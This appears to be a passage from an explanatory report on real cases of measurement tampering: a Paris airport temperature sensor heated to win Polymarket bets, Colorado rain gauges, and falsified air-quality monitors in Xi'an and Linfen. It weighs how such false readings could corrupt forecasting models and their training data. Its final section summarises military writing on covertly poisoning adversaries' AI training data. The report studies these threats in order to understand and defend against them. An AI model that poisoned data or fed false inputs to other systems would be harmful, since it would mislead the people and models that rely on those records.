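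NPR reports that Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found no other station in the area that recorded the jump, which makes a natural cause very unlikely. If the nearby stations averaged 16.5 °C before the jump and 16.2 °C after it, the gap between their average and this station's reading would grow from 0.4 to 5.7 degrees. If a warm wind across the area had raised the other stations to 21 °C, the gap would have been only 0.9 degrees.

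Comparison with other stations can't distinguish a broken thermometer from a working one with something hot beside it, because the other stations would record nothing unusual in either case. Another measurement from the same station can help. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company monitors the station for insurance contracts, told Insurance Journal that humidity fell abruptly at about the same time. Heating air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without changing its moisture lowers its relative humidity by about 27 per cent, for example from 60 to 44 per cent. The fall therefore suggests that the air at the station was warm, unless the station calculates humidity from the same faulty temperature reading.

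| Evidence | Real weather | Faulty thermometer | Heat beside the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes | Rare | Possible | Expected |
| Humidity fell at the same time | Possible | Unlikely | Expected |
| No other station recorded the rise | Very unlikely | Expected | Expected |
| A similar jump nine days earlier | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Winning long-shot bets both times | Coincidence | Coincidence | Expected if deliberate |

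Engine exhaust and other ordinary sources can heat the air at an airport, so the bets are the main sign that someone did it deliberately. If someone did heat the sensor, it accurately measured the air around it, but its readings did not represent the temperature in Paris.

On 19 April Polymarket began using the station at Paris-Le Bourget airport instead, so the bets still depend on a single station. Settling them on the median of three stations would require a cheat to tamper with at least two.

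Comparing neighbouring sensors works less well for rain, because a thunderstorm can soak one town and miss the next. If a gauge has a 30 per cent chance of staying dry when its neighbours record rain, one dry reading would not be suspicious, but ten in a row would happen by chance only about six times in a million, assuming the storms are independent. This test also fails when someone has blocked the neighbouring gauges. The Colorado group tampered with gauges in several towns, so the storm clouds were better evidence because nobody could tamper with them.

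### Officials who ran the monitors

In the Chinese city of Xi'an, people responsible for air-quality readings falsified them. Caixin Global (2018) reports that seven people, including the heads of two district environmental bureaus, received prison terms of 15 to 22 months in June 2017 for tampering with the monitors. Daily Pakistan, citing the state news agency Xinhua, dates the interference to February and March 2016, but Caixin Global describes tampering during the winter heating season "in recent years", so it may have gone on for longer.

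The altered series were concentrations of PM10 and PM2.5, particles up to 10 and 2.5 micrometres across. Staff obstructed the sampling equipment, which lowered the readings. The benefit was apparently cleaner official figures rather than money. NDTV, citing a local newspaper, says that the national environmental authority noticed "abnormal" readings, and a police investigation followed. It is unclear whether the authority compared the readings with those from neighbouring stations or noticed something odd in a single series.

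According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the court reasoned that the sampler was an integral part of the monitoring system, which sent its figures to a national centre for publication in real time. Obstructing the sampler therefore counted as disrupting a computer system, although nobody had to touch the software. Météo-France's complaint similarly alleges tampering with an automated data-processing system.

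Measurements were tampered with in Linfen as well as Xi'an. *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018) reports that 16 people, including Linfen's former head of environmental protection, were sentenced in May 2018 for falsifying the city's air-quality data.

Defences that rely on verification, such as the 2017 defence for linear forecasters, are especially vulnerable to insiders. If the forecaster checks a reading by asking the people who run the station, and those people are falsifying the data, the check won't detect the tampering.

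### How far the cases go

These cases do show that people had the motive and access to tamper with measurements. A few farmers could reach unattended instruments, and officials could order their own staff to interfere. The potential gains have since increased. The Colorado Sun reports that land enrolled in rainfall insurance grew from 98 million acres in 2018 to 291 million in 2023. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that weather and climate betting on Kalshi, another prediction market, had grown by 500 per cent in a year and was on pace for $1.1 billion annually. A cheat only has to control the instrument that settles the bet, so tampering remains possible even if, as Gil argues, people's limited control over the weather makes such markets harder to trade on with inside information.

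The recorded tampering was small in scale compared with many of the experiments. The Colorado scheme took several people months of effort to interfere with gauges in two states, and it left broken equipment behind. Falsifying as many road sensors as BackTime requires looks impractical by hand. An intruder in the database might manage it easily, but none of these cases involved changing stored records. The cases also provide little evidence about the attacks on AI weather models, which spread tiny changes across a global grid.

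A simpler forecaster would be more exposed. A model that predicts electricity demand from the temperature at one airport would have used the Paris readings like any others. False values left in the archives could also enter the training data of later models, even though the people responsible only wanted to win a bet or collect insurance. The harm is hard to estimate. Two wrong daily highs in a year would barely change most models, but a season of missing rain could matter more to a local drought forecast.

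These cases don't show how common tampering is, because successful attempts that nobody noticed are missing. In both Colorado and Paris, people blamed faulty equipment until repeated incidents and suspicious money led them to look further. A single false reading with no large bet or insurance claim would probably have passed as an ordinary fault. The weather official in Colorado had not seen another case of gauge tampering in 31 years of work, which could mean that it is rare or that it usually goes unrecognised. A slow drift like those that fooled the streaming detectors would be even harder to recognise.

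### Models as military targets

None of the tampering in Colorado, Paris, Xi'an or Linfen is known to have targeted a trained forecaster or detector. Writers on military affairs do worry about such attacks. In *The Data Is the Target*, published by Lawfare in November 2026, Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis "opens the door to data corruption as a military strategy". They begin with the growing use of AI to support decisions in the American, Russian, Chinese and Israeli forces, which shows that there are systems worth attacking but not that anyone has corrupted their data.

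Other military writing is about plans and products. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States secretly poison the training data of its adversaries' AI systems. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese military guidance on how units should collect, label and track data. It also describes Chinese companies that sell camouflage, radar reflectors and inflatable decoys as protection against enemy AI. Such decoys change what a sensor observes, and they affect an enemy model's training data only if someone later retrains the model on those observations.
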